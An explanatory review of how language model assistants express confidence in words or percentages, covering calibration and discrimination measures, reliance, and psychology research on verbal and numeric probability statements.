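# Verbal and numeric confidence statements from language model assistants

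## Confidence statements and how their effects are measured

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that answers questions in conversation. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so someone who doesn't already know the subject has little way to tell them apart. A confidence statement is a word, phrase or number given with an answer that gives that person some indication of how likely the answer is to be right.

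Suppose someone asks an assistant when the Suez Canal opened. The reply could take any of these forms:

- The Suez Canal opened in 1869.
- The Suez Canal probably opened in 1869.
- The Suez Canal opened in 1869 (80% confident).
- The Suez Canal probably opened in 1869 (80% confident).

"Probably" is a verbal confidence statement, and "80% confident" is a numeric one. Numeric statements also include frequencies ("right 8 times in 10") and ranges ("70 to 90%"). If an assistant gives the same date with each of these four statements, the chance that the date is right stays the same, but readers may understand the replies differently and act on them differently.

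Psychologists have studied the choice between words and numbers for decades, in weather forecasting, medicine and climate reports. Research on language models is newer. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, collected 53 publications since 2022 on how models express uncertainty and found that most used numbers alone. Few experiments show readers both forms in chat answers. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of a single form or of advice between people, and neither kind necessarily applies to the choice between words and numbers in a chat assistant.

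In machine learning, "verbalized confidence" often means a number that the model writes in its text, so a paper with that phrase in its title may not study words like "probably".

### Where the statements come from

Models sometimes express confidence or doubt without being asked. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "it appears" or "I think", and models learn to hedge from the human writing they are trained on. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. This result covers one task and an older generation of models, but it shows that readers may see few hedges unless they ask for them.

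An unprompted hedge is also hard to interpret. People hedge to be polite or to avoid blame as well as to signal doubt, and Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that a model's expressed confidence may reflect a learned style of communication. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to counter this by training a model to match its hedges to how much its answers to the same question vary. Such hedges track the model's own uncertainty, but an answer without a hedge can still be wrong, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

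A model may also state its confidence because a user, developer or researcher requested it, which is called elicited confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prints in full a prompt that begins "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100" and is sent as a separate request after the model has answered. The prompt also explains that 70 means "moderately confident", so it ties a phrase to a number. With other prompts, the model gives its answer and the probability together. Wang and Zhang describe a version in which the model gives several candidate answers with probabilities that must add up to 1 (Paris 0.62, London 0.18 and so on), so a higher probability for one candidate leaves less for the others.

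Researchers can elicit verbal confidence statements in the same way. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, told models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers chose which phrase each answer used, and at first the phrase was unrelated to how likely the answer was to be right.

A third kind of statement comes from the model's token probabilities rather than its text. Models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. Users normally never see these probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues read the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For short free-text answers, they showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the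 probability of "true".

An interface can turn such a score into a label. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a tool that colours each token by its probability in five tiers, with dark green for 0.8 and above and light green for 0.6 to 0.8. The same score could also be shown as the words "high confidence" or the figure "85%". Limited access to token probabilities restricts this approach. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in June 2025 ChatGPT's programming interface returned only the five most probable tokens at each step, and Gemini returned no probabilities. Another limit is that a token probability measures how likely the model is to use that wording, so a true claim can have a low score because several other wordings would have served equally well.

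Someone who sees "80%" on a screen cannot tell which of these processes produced it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence level. If an assistant attaches "80%" to many answers and about 80% of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. Researchers have a standard measure for each.

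Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures miscalibration. To compute it, sort the answers into groups ("bins") by stated confidence. In each bin, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

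Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are right and conf is their average confidence. A value of zero means that acc and conf are equal in every bin, which is perfect calibration by this measure. The usual reference is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues (2015).

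AUC, short for "area under the curve" and printed in some papers as AUROC, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_r N_w} \sum_{i=1}^{N_r} \sum_{j=1}^{N_w} \Bigl[\mathbf{1}(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(C_i = C_j)\Bigr]$$

Here, $N_r$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ is the confidence in a right answer, $C_j$ is the confidence in a wrong answer, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

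Take 100 answers in five groups of 20, and two assistants that give exactly the same answers with different percentages beside them.

| Group of 20 | Right | Wrong | Calibrated assistant | Gap | Overconfident assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 80% | 30 points |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0 | 85% | 25 points |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 70% | 0 | 90% | 20 points |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 95% | 15 points |
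| 5 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 0 | 99% | 9 points |

The calibrated assistant has an ECE of 0. The overconfident assistant's gaps average 19.8 points, an ECE of about 0.20.

The AUC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,260 pairs, and the two are tied in 380. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (1,260 + 190) / 2,100, or 0.69. Both assistants have the same AUC because the inflated percentages rank the answers in the same order as the honest ones. Kim and Kang (2026) note in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that AUC depends only on ranking, so rescaling alone cannot change it. A developer who knew the overconfident assistant's record could correct its calibration with a conversion table, but a table that kept the confidence levels distinct and in the same order would not make the assistant any better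 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Conversely, confidence statements can be perfectly calibrated without helping a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant attached "70%" to all 100 answers, of which 70 are right, its calibration would be perfect, but its AUC would be 0.5 because the 30 errors would have the same rating as the correct answers.

Ties matter more for verbal statements than for percentages, because verbal statements usually have fewer levels and so produce more ties. The AUC formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties. Under that rule, the two assistants in the table would score 0.60 instead of 0.69, and the assistant with a uniform 70% would score 0, although its statements are no worse than guessing. If an assistant said "possibly" for the lowest two groups and "probably" for the other three, its AUC would be 0.64 with half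 credit for ties and 0.41 with none. A study that gave no credit for ties could therefore find verbal statements worse than chance simply because the assistant used only two words.

ECE is harder to calculate for verbal confidence because each phrase, such as "probably", must first be assigned a number. Wang and Zhang list the usual methods: human ratings of each phrase, a conversion learned from a small set of answers already marked right or wrong, or a second model that reads the phrase in context. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, released a large set of hedging expressions with human ratings for this purpose, and a program that converts hedges into scores. The number chosen can change the ECE considerably. An assistant that said "probably" on all 100 answers in the example would have an ECE of 0 if the phrase counted as 70%,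 and 0.10 if it counted as 80%. AUC avoids this problem as long as the phrases have an agreed order.

Both measures also depend on the rule for marking answers correct. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient rule with one that required an exact match, measured accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on average. Such a drop can change ECE even when every confidence statement stays the same. Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure alongside ECE.

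Both measures mostly miss false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the knowledge behind it warrants. Replacing "80%" with "80.4%" would change an assistant's ECE by less than half a percentage point. But one extra mistake in a group of 20 answers changes accuracy by 5 points, so a sample that small could not justify the decimal.

### Reliance and trust

Researchers can apply ECE and AUC to the confidence statements themselves or to readers' beliefs, by asking readers to estimate the chance that an answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues did both and found that readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's own probabilities did. Neither metric measures how people act on an answer.

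Reliance means acting on the assistant's answer. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Trust is a user's attitude towards the assistant, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice and argues that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the right answers. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or think highly of it because it tends to agree with them.

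The 100 answers show that reliance can change while discrimination stays the same. A user who acts only on answers marked 80% or higher would act on 40 of the calibrated assistant's answers, 6 of them wrong, and ignore 36 of the 70 right ones. With the overconfident assistant, the same user would act on all 100 answers, including the 30 wrong ones, even though the AUC is the same. Neither calibration nor discrimination affects the reliance of a user who accepts every answer regardless of its stated confidence.

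People can also get better at telling good answers from bad without making better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, which tested only verbal confidence statements, matching the phrase to the model's confidence improved participants' calibration and discrimination, but their own answers became no more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, and in 82% of responses they chose the option the model had defended. A warning is of limited use to people who have no alternative answer, at least when the experiment requires them to choose one.

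People's reports of their behaviour can also differ from what they do, so relying on a single measure can be misleading. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several levels of detail at which an interface can mark a model's uncertainty. Marking it at the level of relations within the answer led participants to report more reliance on the AI, follow fewer links and run fewer web searches, but they did not agree with the AI more often.

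The share of decisions in which people agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, doesn't depend on whether the AI was right. Counting wrong final answers after wrong advice comes closer to measuring overreliance, but it also includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore ask participants to answer first, then show them the advice, then let them revise their answer. Researchers can then measure relative AI reliance, which is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and relative self-reliance, which is how often people who start out right keep their answer after wrong advice. This design fits a radiologist with a second reader better than it fits chat, where people often ask because they have no answer of their own.

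### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment that shows one group "probably" and another "80%" compares words with numbers only if nothing else differs between the groups, which is hard to arrange.

Answers used to compare confidence statements have to be otherwise identical, including their explanations, so the safest procedure is to write the answer once and change only the confidence statement. When Steyvers and colleagues told a model to sound unsure about a physics question, it opened with a hedge and then gave reasons for doubt, including a mistaken worry about the direction of two carts that had stuck together. Readers of that version saw a weaker argument as well as the hedge. In the same experiments, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging the answers.

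The phrase and the number should also express the same underlying confidence. Kim and Kang tested five models on four sets of questions, keeping each model's answers fixed and changing only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities. After the question alone, the average token-probability score was 0.149, with an AUC of 0.568. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average was 0.732, with an AUC of 0.757. The percentages that the models gave on request had an AUC of 0.702, better than token probabilities in the first setting and worse in the second. A study that took its percentages from a request and its phrases from token probabilities would therefore mostly compare two sources of confidence. The phrases and numbers should also have the same number of levels, because a finer scale starts with an advantage.

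Comparing the effects of verbal and numeric confidence statements requires a phrase and a number that are equally strong, which is difficult because people interpret the same phrase differently. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, using lottery tickets and no AI. Participants were told their chance of winning 200 pence, as either a phrase or a percentage, and named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. The experimenters paired "likely" with 75%, but participants who saw the phrase translated it as 69% on average, with individual answers from 25% to 100%.

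Mandel and colleagues (2021) had earlier run the verbal group first and given the numeric group the median of its translations. This balances the groups on average, but the median is a poor match for participants whose translations are far from it. Bodenberger and Thommes instead compared only participants whose translation was close to the intended number, and also matched them on age and gender. Those who had seen "likely" still asked about 23 pence less for the ticket than those who had seen 75%. The difference between "about as likely as not" and 50% was about 14 pence, and there was no clear difference at the other three levels.

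This suggests that form can matter even when people understand the meaning. However, the matching left only 61 of the 149 people in the verbal group in the comparison for "likely". They were selected by a translation they gave after making their decisions, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. The study also used lottery odds, which are facts about the draw, whereas an assistant's "80%" is a judgement about its own answer that a reader may have reason to doubt.

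The selling price illustrates the last requirement, a measure of behaviour alongside ratings. Chat studies do not always include one. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared verbal and numeric confidence directly. In the study, 5,151 adults in the United States each saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some with "high" or "low" confidence labels and others with 85% or 30%. The design also varied whether the answer was right, which many studies of impressions do not do. It is unclear whether readers take "low" to mean 30%. Another group saw confidence expressed in sentences that referred to agreement among experts or sources, with source icons beside them, so this group differed from the percentage groups in more than the use of words instead of numbers. Participants rated the answer's accuracy, whether they had enough information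 to judge it, their trust and their overall impression, and later how likely they were to use or recommend the chatbot, but they did not have to act on the answer or bear the consequences of a mistake.

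## The case for percentages

The fullest case for numbers comes from research on intelligence reports. After the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq, agencies introduced rules for stating probability. Nearly all chose a fixed list of phrases, each with a range of percentages, such as 80 to 90% for "highly likely". Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers? Communicating probability in intelligence analysis*, argue that the agencies should use numbers instead. A year later, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, they also reviewed evidence from medicine, law and climate science, and again favoured precise numbers for decisions with serious consequences.

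Three claims support using percentages: people can use a number in a calculation, they can compare it with what happened, and they tend to want one when someone else is giving the estimate. Nearly all the evidence comes from people advising other people. Dhami and Mandel list how AI sources affect these preferences as an open question.

### Using a number in a decision

Suppose checking an assistant's answer takes 2 minutes and acting on a wrong one costs 10. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, acting without checking costs $10(1-p)$ minutes on average. Assuming that a check always catches an error, it is worth making when

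$$10(1-p) > 2, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.8.$$

Suppose checking an answer takes 2 minutes and acting on a wrong one loses 10. If the answer is 65% likely to be right, acting on it without checking loses 3.5 minutes on average, so the user should check. At 85%, the average loss is 1.5 minutes, so the user should act. If the assistant says only "probably", a user who reads the word as 65% will check and one who reads it as 85% will not, and people's readings of such phrases vary at least that much. Acting on a 65% answer wastes 1.5 minutes on average compared with checking it, and checking an 85% answer wastes half a minute compared with acting on it.

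Whether an answer is worth checking depends on the user as well as on how likely the answer is to be correct. If a check takes $c$ minutes and a mistake would lose the user $L$ minutes, they should check any answer whose probability of being correct is below $1 - c/L$. For a two-minute check and a 200-minute loss, that threshold is 99%. Users with different thresholds can all use the same percentage, because each can compare it with their own threshold. Words are poorly suited to high thresholds, since "very likely" does not separate 90% from 99%. Dhami and Mandel report that people use no more than about ten probability phrases on average, and that readers take phrases meant for very small chances to mean much larger ones.

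A fixed list of phrases solves part of this problem. The list in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* assigns "quite likely" to confidence between 70 and 80% and "very likely" to 80 to 90%. A user who knew the list could check "quite likely" answers and act on "very likely" ones. But if an error wasted 8 minutes instead of 10, the threshold would be 75%, in the middle of "quite likely", and the user could no longer decide from that phrase alone whether to check.

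Phrases may also carry advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment on forecasts in which phrases conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers did the opposite. This favours numbers when the assistant does not know how a mistake would affect the user.

Numbers also make it easier to combine uncertain claims. If an answer depends on two independent claims that are each 80% likely, the chance that both are true is 64%, so the answer is worth checking. The user can't do this calculation with two claims marked "probably". Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) found in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* that people calculated better with single numbers than with words. Dhami and Mandel report that people given words were more likely to say they had guessed, and that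 numeric ranges worked no better than words. The advantage of single percentages may therefore not extend to an assistant that says "70 to 90%".

Experiments on decisions give the argument less support. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) found that people made about equally good decisions, on average, with words and with numbers. In one experiment, participants bid for lotteries whose odds appeared as words, numbers or pictures. They won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numbers, but their bids were almost identical. The participants had supplied the phrases themselves, so nobody had to interpret another person's wording. In a later experiment, one person saw the odds and described them to another, who then bid. Average bids and expected winnings were again the same for both forms. The exception was a task with four possible outcomes instead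 of two, in which people's estimates of how often an event would happen were less accurate with words.

Wallsten and Budescu explain that "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". People who must act on a phrase settle on a value near the middle of its meaning, so their misreadings tend to cancel out across a group. Individual decisions still varied somewhat more with words than with percentages, and an average can hide that. If some users check when they should act and just as many act when they should check, the total number of checks looks right even though all of them chose badly. But misreadings near the threshold do little harm, because at 80% checking and acting are equally good choices.

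### Scoring and accountability

Anyone can score a stated percentage once the answer is known to be right or wrong. A common method, the Brier score, takes the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A claim of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. This rule rewards honesty, because an assistant that is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question averages 0.24 if it says "60%" and 0.28 if it says "80%".

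A forecast of "probably" can't be scored until someone decides what the word meant, and a speaker whose forecast failed can choose a convenient meaning afterwards. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, mention that the psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom suggested experts like words partly because nobody can check a verbal forecast as they would a numeric one. The choice of phrase can also reduce the blame for a mistake. Dhami and Mandel describe research in which forecasters who had given an unlikely event "a small chance" lost less credibility when it happened than those who had called it "doubtful".

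Scores also help forecasters improve. Dhami and Mandel cite studies of geopolitical forecasting in which numeric estimates let researchers measure accuracy and find methods that improved it. Intelligence analysts have more recently received similar feedback. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* (2015), Dhami, Mandel, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock had already urged American agencies to explore numeric probabilities "wherever feasible".

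Researchers can score words too, with some preparation. *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments* (1993) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether factual statements were true, using numbers in one session and phrases of their own choice in another. They also indicated which probabilities each phrase covered, so the researchers could convert the phrases into numbers. Probability scores were almost identical for the two forms, although participants were more overconfident when they used words. Accountability therefore requires that everyone can tell what a confidence statement means before the outcome is known. A percentage meets this requirement on its own, but a phrase needs a published definition or a record of how often answers with that phrase have been right.

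Only the developer of a chat assistant can act on its calibration score. Ulmer and colleagues trace one strand of research to a 2022 method that asks a model for percentages and then trains it to calibrate them. A single user has much less evidence. One wrong answer marked "80%" doesn't show that the assistant is overconfident, because one in five such answers should be wrong. If only 60 of 100 such answers were right, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence, but few users keep count or find out which answers were wrong. Users can hold an assistant accountable for its percentages only if the developer or an outside tester records how often its answers are right at each percentage and publishes the results.

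### The preference paradox

People often prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, called this the preference paradox and tested it with forecasts of basketball games. They asked four experts (sports writers and broadcasters) how likely various events were in coming games, and three used words for almost every prediction. Students then chose whether to see the experts' forecasts in words or numbers, and used them to rank gambles for money. Budescu and Wallsten report that 27 of the students (75%) always chose numbers and 4 (11%) always chose words. When 21 of the students later had to make forecasts for other people, 14 used words.

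Wallsten, Budescu and two colleagues conducted a 1993 survey of 442 undergraduates, graduate nursing students and business students. They found that 65% preferred to give probabilities in words, but 70% preferred to receive them as numbers. Those who favoured words found them easier, more natural and more personal, while those who favoured numbers valued their precision. Many respondents would switch to giving numbers if they had solid evidence or if the occasion was important enough to justify the effort.

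The name can make the pattern sound more common than it was. In the survey, 35% of respondents held both preferences, as did 47% of the decision makers in Erev and Cohen's study. Almost nobody had the opposite combination, numbers for giving and words for receiving. If every respondent in the survey chose one form for each role, the percentages imply the following split:

| | Prefer to receive numbers | Prefer to receive words |
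|---|---|---|
| Prefer to give words | 35% | 30% |
| Prefer to give numbers | 35% | about 0% |

About two-thirds therefore wanted the same form in both roles. Still, a majority preferred to receive estimates as numbers. Budescu and Wallsten cite similar evidence from medicine, a 1988 study in which 50 of 66 physicians preferred to give their judgements in words, while 38 of 64 patients preferred to receive numbers.

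Erev and Cohen's evidence is the stronger of the two, because their participants chose which information to use when money depended on it. However, the students' rankings and expected payoffs were about the same with words as with numbers, so getting their preferred form did not improve their choices. The preference may also depend on the kind of uncertainty. Dhami and Mandel report that speakers tend to use numbers for chance variation and words for gaps in their own knowledge, and an assistant's doubt about a date or a definition usually comes from a gap in knowledge.

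Speakers' preference for words over numbers matters less for a chat assistant. People choose words partly because estimating a number takes effort, while software can produce a percentage on request with little extra work. Users' preferences therefore deserve more weight, but the classic studies asked about estimates from people, and students who trusted a sportswriter's "70%" might not want the same figure from a chatbot.

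### The objection from weak numeracy

Many people have difficulty understanding and using numbers, so one objection to percentages is that these people would understand "probably" better. Dhami and Mandel (2021) accept that people with poor numeracy may misunderstand numbers, and that numbers are harder to obtain from experts. But they argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas the problems with words are "endemic".

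In their later review, Dhami and Mandel add that weak numeracy makes words harder to use too. More numerate people distinguish better between phrases, and their interpretations change less from one subject to another. Early evidence suggests that phrases have vaguer meanings for less numerate people. In one study of medical information, more numerate people remembered the numbers better, but numeracy was unrelated to how understandable or useful people found the information, or to whether they intended to take the medicine. Another study found that precise numbers did not harm the performance of people with extremely low numeracy scores compared with those who scored extremely high.

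These findings undermine the assumption that words are safer for less numerate people, but they do not show that such people can use percentages as well as everyone else. People may find a number understandable and still use it incorrectly, and the check-or-act rule requires some arithmetic. One study in the review also gives some support to the assumption. When a forecast given as a number or a range failed, less numerate participants judged the forecaster more wrong than other participants did, even though the sample as a whole was fairly numerate. The argument that people can be trained is also more convincing for intelligence officers, whose employer can send them on a course, than for the general public using a chatbot.

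### What the case assumes

The check-or-act rule works only if the percentages are calibrated. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a user who checked every answer would spend 200 minutes. A user who checked only those marked below 80% would spend 180 minutes with the calibrated assistant (on 60 checks and 6 undetected errors) but 300 with the overconfident one (on no checks and 30 undetected errors). With the overconfident assistant, the user would do better to ignore the percentages and check everything. Models' percentages are often poorly calibrated.

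An overconfident assistant could mislead people as badly by saying "very likely" too often as by giving percentages that are too high. Percentages make the error easier to measure and correct, but that does not help someone who relies on one before the correction.

Readers also have to take the number literally. Wallsten and Budescu cite evidence that people treat numbers from others as somewhat vague, though less so than words, and that their interpretation depends on context. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners often hear multiples of five as approximations. A user may therefore take "80%" to mean "about 80%", which is precise enough for the check-or-act rule unless the threshold is close to 80%.

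Dhami and Mandel accept that a numeric range may be the best option when a precise figure would misrepresent what is known. They also accept that words may be ideal in most everyday situations, because they let conversation flow. By that standard, the answer to a casual question about the opening of the Suez Canal hardly needs a percentage, but an answer about the dose of a medicine might.

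## The case for words

People who favour verbal confidence statements want assistants to express doubt more like a friend would. A friend who is asked whether the museum is open on Monday might say "probably, but they changed their hours recently". Few friends would say "75%". The verbal answer fits the conversation, gives a reason for the doubt and avoids a figure that the friend couldn't defend. Nearly all the evidence comes from people speaking to other people.

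### Conversation and reasons

People learn words for uncertainty early and use them often. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2020) cites estimates that English speakers learn "maybe" at about four and a half and "percent" at about eight. It also cites a study in which family doctors gave a numeric estimate in only 11% of 70 consultations about heart disease risk. Ulmer and colleagues name medicine as a field where speakers prefer numbers, but the study they cite found that most family doctors described the risks of drug reactions in words.

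Patients do not always want numbers either. In a 1991 study that Juanchich and Sirota describe, 35% of patients preferred words, 32% preferred numbers, 8% wanted both and 22% had no preference.

A bolder claim is that people reason better in words. Zimmer argued in the 1980s that people had talked about uncertainty long before mathematicians invented probability theory, so using numbers takes more effort and invites bias. His experiments seemed to confirm this, but Budescu and Wallsten note that he gave participants only about five response categories and did not compare words with numbers directly. In a more direct test in 1990, Rapoport and colleagues had people judge which of two urns a series of coloured balls came from. Each participant answered both in numbers and in phrases of their own choice, and the two were about equally accurate.

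Unlike a person, an assistant doesn't find one form harder to think in than the other, so the case for words has to rest on how they help the listener. One possible benefit is that words can include a reason for doubt. A user who hears "Probably, but the website lists different hours for holidays" knows what to check. If that halves the two-minute check in the earlier example, the threshold for checking rises from 80% to 90%, so more answers are worth checking.

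But an assistant could also say "80%, because the website lists different hours for holidays", so this is an argument for giving reasons. Words make it easier to give reasons but don't require them. The reasons also have to be true, because a model that invents a plausible one could send the user to check the wrong thing. Ulmer and colleagues want models to explain their doubts, but they acknowledge that explaining a model's answers is already difficult and that researchers have no agreed standard for measuring its uncertainty.

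### Matching precision to knowledge

The argument about precision comes from Budescu and Wallsten, who distinguish the event, the speaker's uncertainty about it and the statement that expresses the uncertainty. Each can be precise or vague. "The temperature at noon will be above 75°F" describes a precise event, because anyone with a thermometer can check it. "Noon will be warm" describes a vague one, and a 70% chance of it means little until someone decides what counts as warm. Many chat answers make similarly vague claims. For example, if an assistant is "80% sure" that a cover letter is strong, nobody can tell whether it was right.

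Budescu and Wallsten define precise uncertainty with an imaginary spinner that has $N$ equal sectors. Let $E_i$ be the event that it stops in one of $i$ chosen sectors, which has probability $i/N$. For a claim $A$, the speaker looks for a number $i$ such that

$$E_i \prec A \prec E_{i+1},$$

where $\prec$ means "is less likely than". The more sectors the speaker can use and still place $A$ confidently between two neighbouring events, the more precise their uncertainty is. A weather forecaster might be confident with five sectors that $A$ lies between $E_3$ and $E_4$, or between 60% and 80%, but be unable to place it with ten. That forecaster can honestly say "there is a good chance", but "72%" would be false precision.

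A statement can be no more precise than the speaker's uncertainty, which can be no more precise than the event. The resulting advice, which researchers usually call the congruence principle, is to match the precision of a statement to the precision of the uncertainty behind it. This means that a statement should not be too vague either. Someone who knows that a fair die has a one in six chance of showing a four should not say only that a four is "unlikely". Similarly, a developer who has measured how often an assistant is right on a certain kind of question has grounds for giving a number.

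Some evidence suggests that people struggle to put vague opinions into numbers. In the 1993 experiment on factual statements, participants answered "50%" more often than its verbal counterpart, "toss-up". Budescu and Wallsten suggest that people with only a vague opinion may choose 50% because they can defend it whatever the outcome, while words let them express the opinion more honestly.

The congruence principle rules out an unjustified "72%" but allows a range such as "60 to 80%". Wallsten and Budescu acknowledge that a range, unlike a phrase, shows both roughly where the probability lies and how imprecise it is. They think phrases make up for this with finer shades of meaning, such as which values within the range are more plausible. Speakers may not value those shades much. Juanchich and Sirota describe three studies by Du and colleagues (2013) in which people chose between words and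 numbers, such as "possible" and "a likelihood of 30%–40%". On average, most chose the numbers.

### When speakers choose words

Juanchich and Sirota tested whether the kind of uncertainty affects how people express it. Participants judged facts they were unlikely to know (whether Reynes is a small French village, and whether the Luster is a Norwegian fish), other people's choices (giving blood or bungee jumping when asked) and chance events (rolling an even number or drawing a heart). They could answer however they liked, speaking to an interviewer in the first experiment and writing online in the second.

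In both experiments, people mostly used words for facts and other people's choices, and numbers for chance. But only the chance events came with exact probabilities, so the third experiment supplied a pie chart showing a 25% or 50% probability for every question. The table gives the share of answers that used words alone.

| Question | Interview (55 people) | Written (201 people) | Written, with pie chart (220 people) |
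|---|---|---|---|
| French village | 80% | 69% | 43% |
| Norwegian fish | 86% | 69% | 44% |
| Giving blood | 76% | 67% | 47% |
| Bungee jumping | 73% | 66% | 41% |
| Rolling a die | 38% | 24% | 36% |
| Drawing a card | 35% | 36% | 34% |

With the charts, the share of verbal answers to the two factual questions fell from 69% to about 44%, and most of the difference between facts and chance disappeared. The overall test for differences between kinds of uncertainty was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Juanchich and Sirota conclude that the kind of uncertainty still mattered, citing significant differences between facts and chance (p = 0.024) and between other people's choices and chance (p = 0.048). But they made six such pairwise comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Their coding may also have exaggerated the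 use of numbers for chance, because it counted as numeric any answer that mentioned how many outcomes were possible, such as "there are three odd numbers on a die".

The preference for words therefore seems to depend largely on whether the speaker has a precise probability to report. An assistant whose developer has a well-tested score for its answers is more like the participants with the pie chart, who gave a number in most of their answers but none in about four in ten.

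Speakers may also choose words rather than numbers because they want listeners to act differently from one another. Budescu and Wallsten describe a 1991 experiment in which a forecaster saw a spinner with three sectors and described the odds to three people, who each placed a bet. Some groups earned most when the three bet the same way, and others when they spread their bets. Forecasters used words increasingly often over the rounds in groups that earned most by spreading their bets, but not in the other groups. An assistant also gives similar answers to many people, and vague wording could stop them all making the same mistake. But its users do not usually share their winnings, so another user's gain does not help someone who loses by misreading "likely".

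### Phrases that encourage or discourage action

"There is some chance that this answer is right" and "It is doubtful that this answer is right" could both describe a probability of 30%, but the first draws attention to the chance that the answer is right and the second to the chance that it is wrong. Psychologists call this directionality. Teigen and Brun (1999) studied its effects on decisions, predictions and reasoning about probability in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*.

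Researchers can identify a phrase's direction by asking people to complete a sentence. People would naturally finish "It is possible that she will win, because…" with a reason why she might win, and "It is doubtful that she will win, because…" with a reason why she might not. *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (2003) combined this test with ratings of how well each phrase described probabilities from 0 to 1. The ratings helped predict a phrase's direction, so direction is related to numerical meaning.

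Teigen and Brun (2003) report that a phrase's direction, positive or negative, affects people's predictions and decisions. Gu, Honda and colleagues, in *The rational side of decision "bias" based on verbal probabilities*, summarise earlier findings that people tend to take more risks after positive phrases and fewer after negative ones.

Choosing between positive and negative wording can be useful when a speaker knows what is at stake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a wild mushroom is poisonous. "It is unlikely to be poisonous" and "There is a chance that it is poisonous" are both accurate, but the second is the better warning to someone about to eat it. Speakers can make a similar choice with numbers. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) gives the example of a yoghurt with 25% fat, which a seller can also describe as 75% fat free. An assistant can present an answer as 80% likely to be right or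 20% likely to be wrong. But a reader given a number can work out the other description by subtraction, while a reader told that there is "some chance" cannot tell whether "doubtful" would have been equally accurate.

When the assistant doesn't know the stakes, a phrase's positive or negative direction can mislead users. With the 80% threshold from the earlier example, an answer that is 30% likely to be right needs checking, whether the assistant says it has "some chance" of being right or calls it "doubtful". A user who checks only after "doubtful" has let the wording change a decision that should depend only on the probability and the costs.

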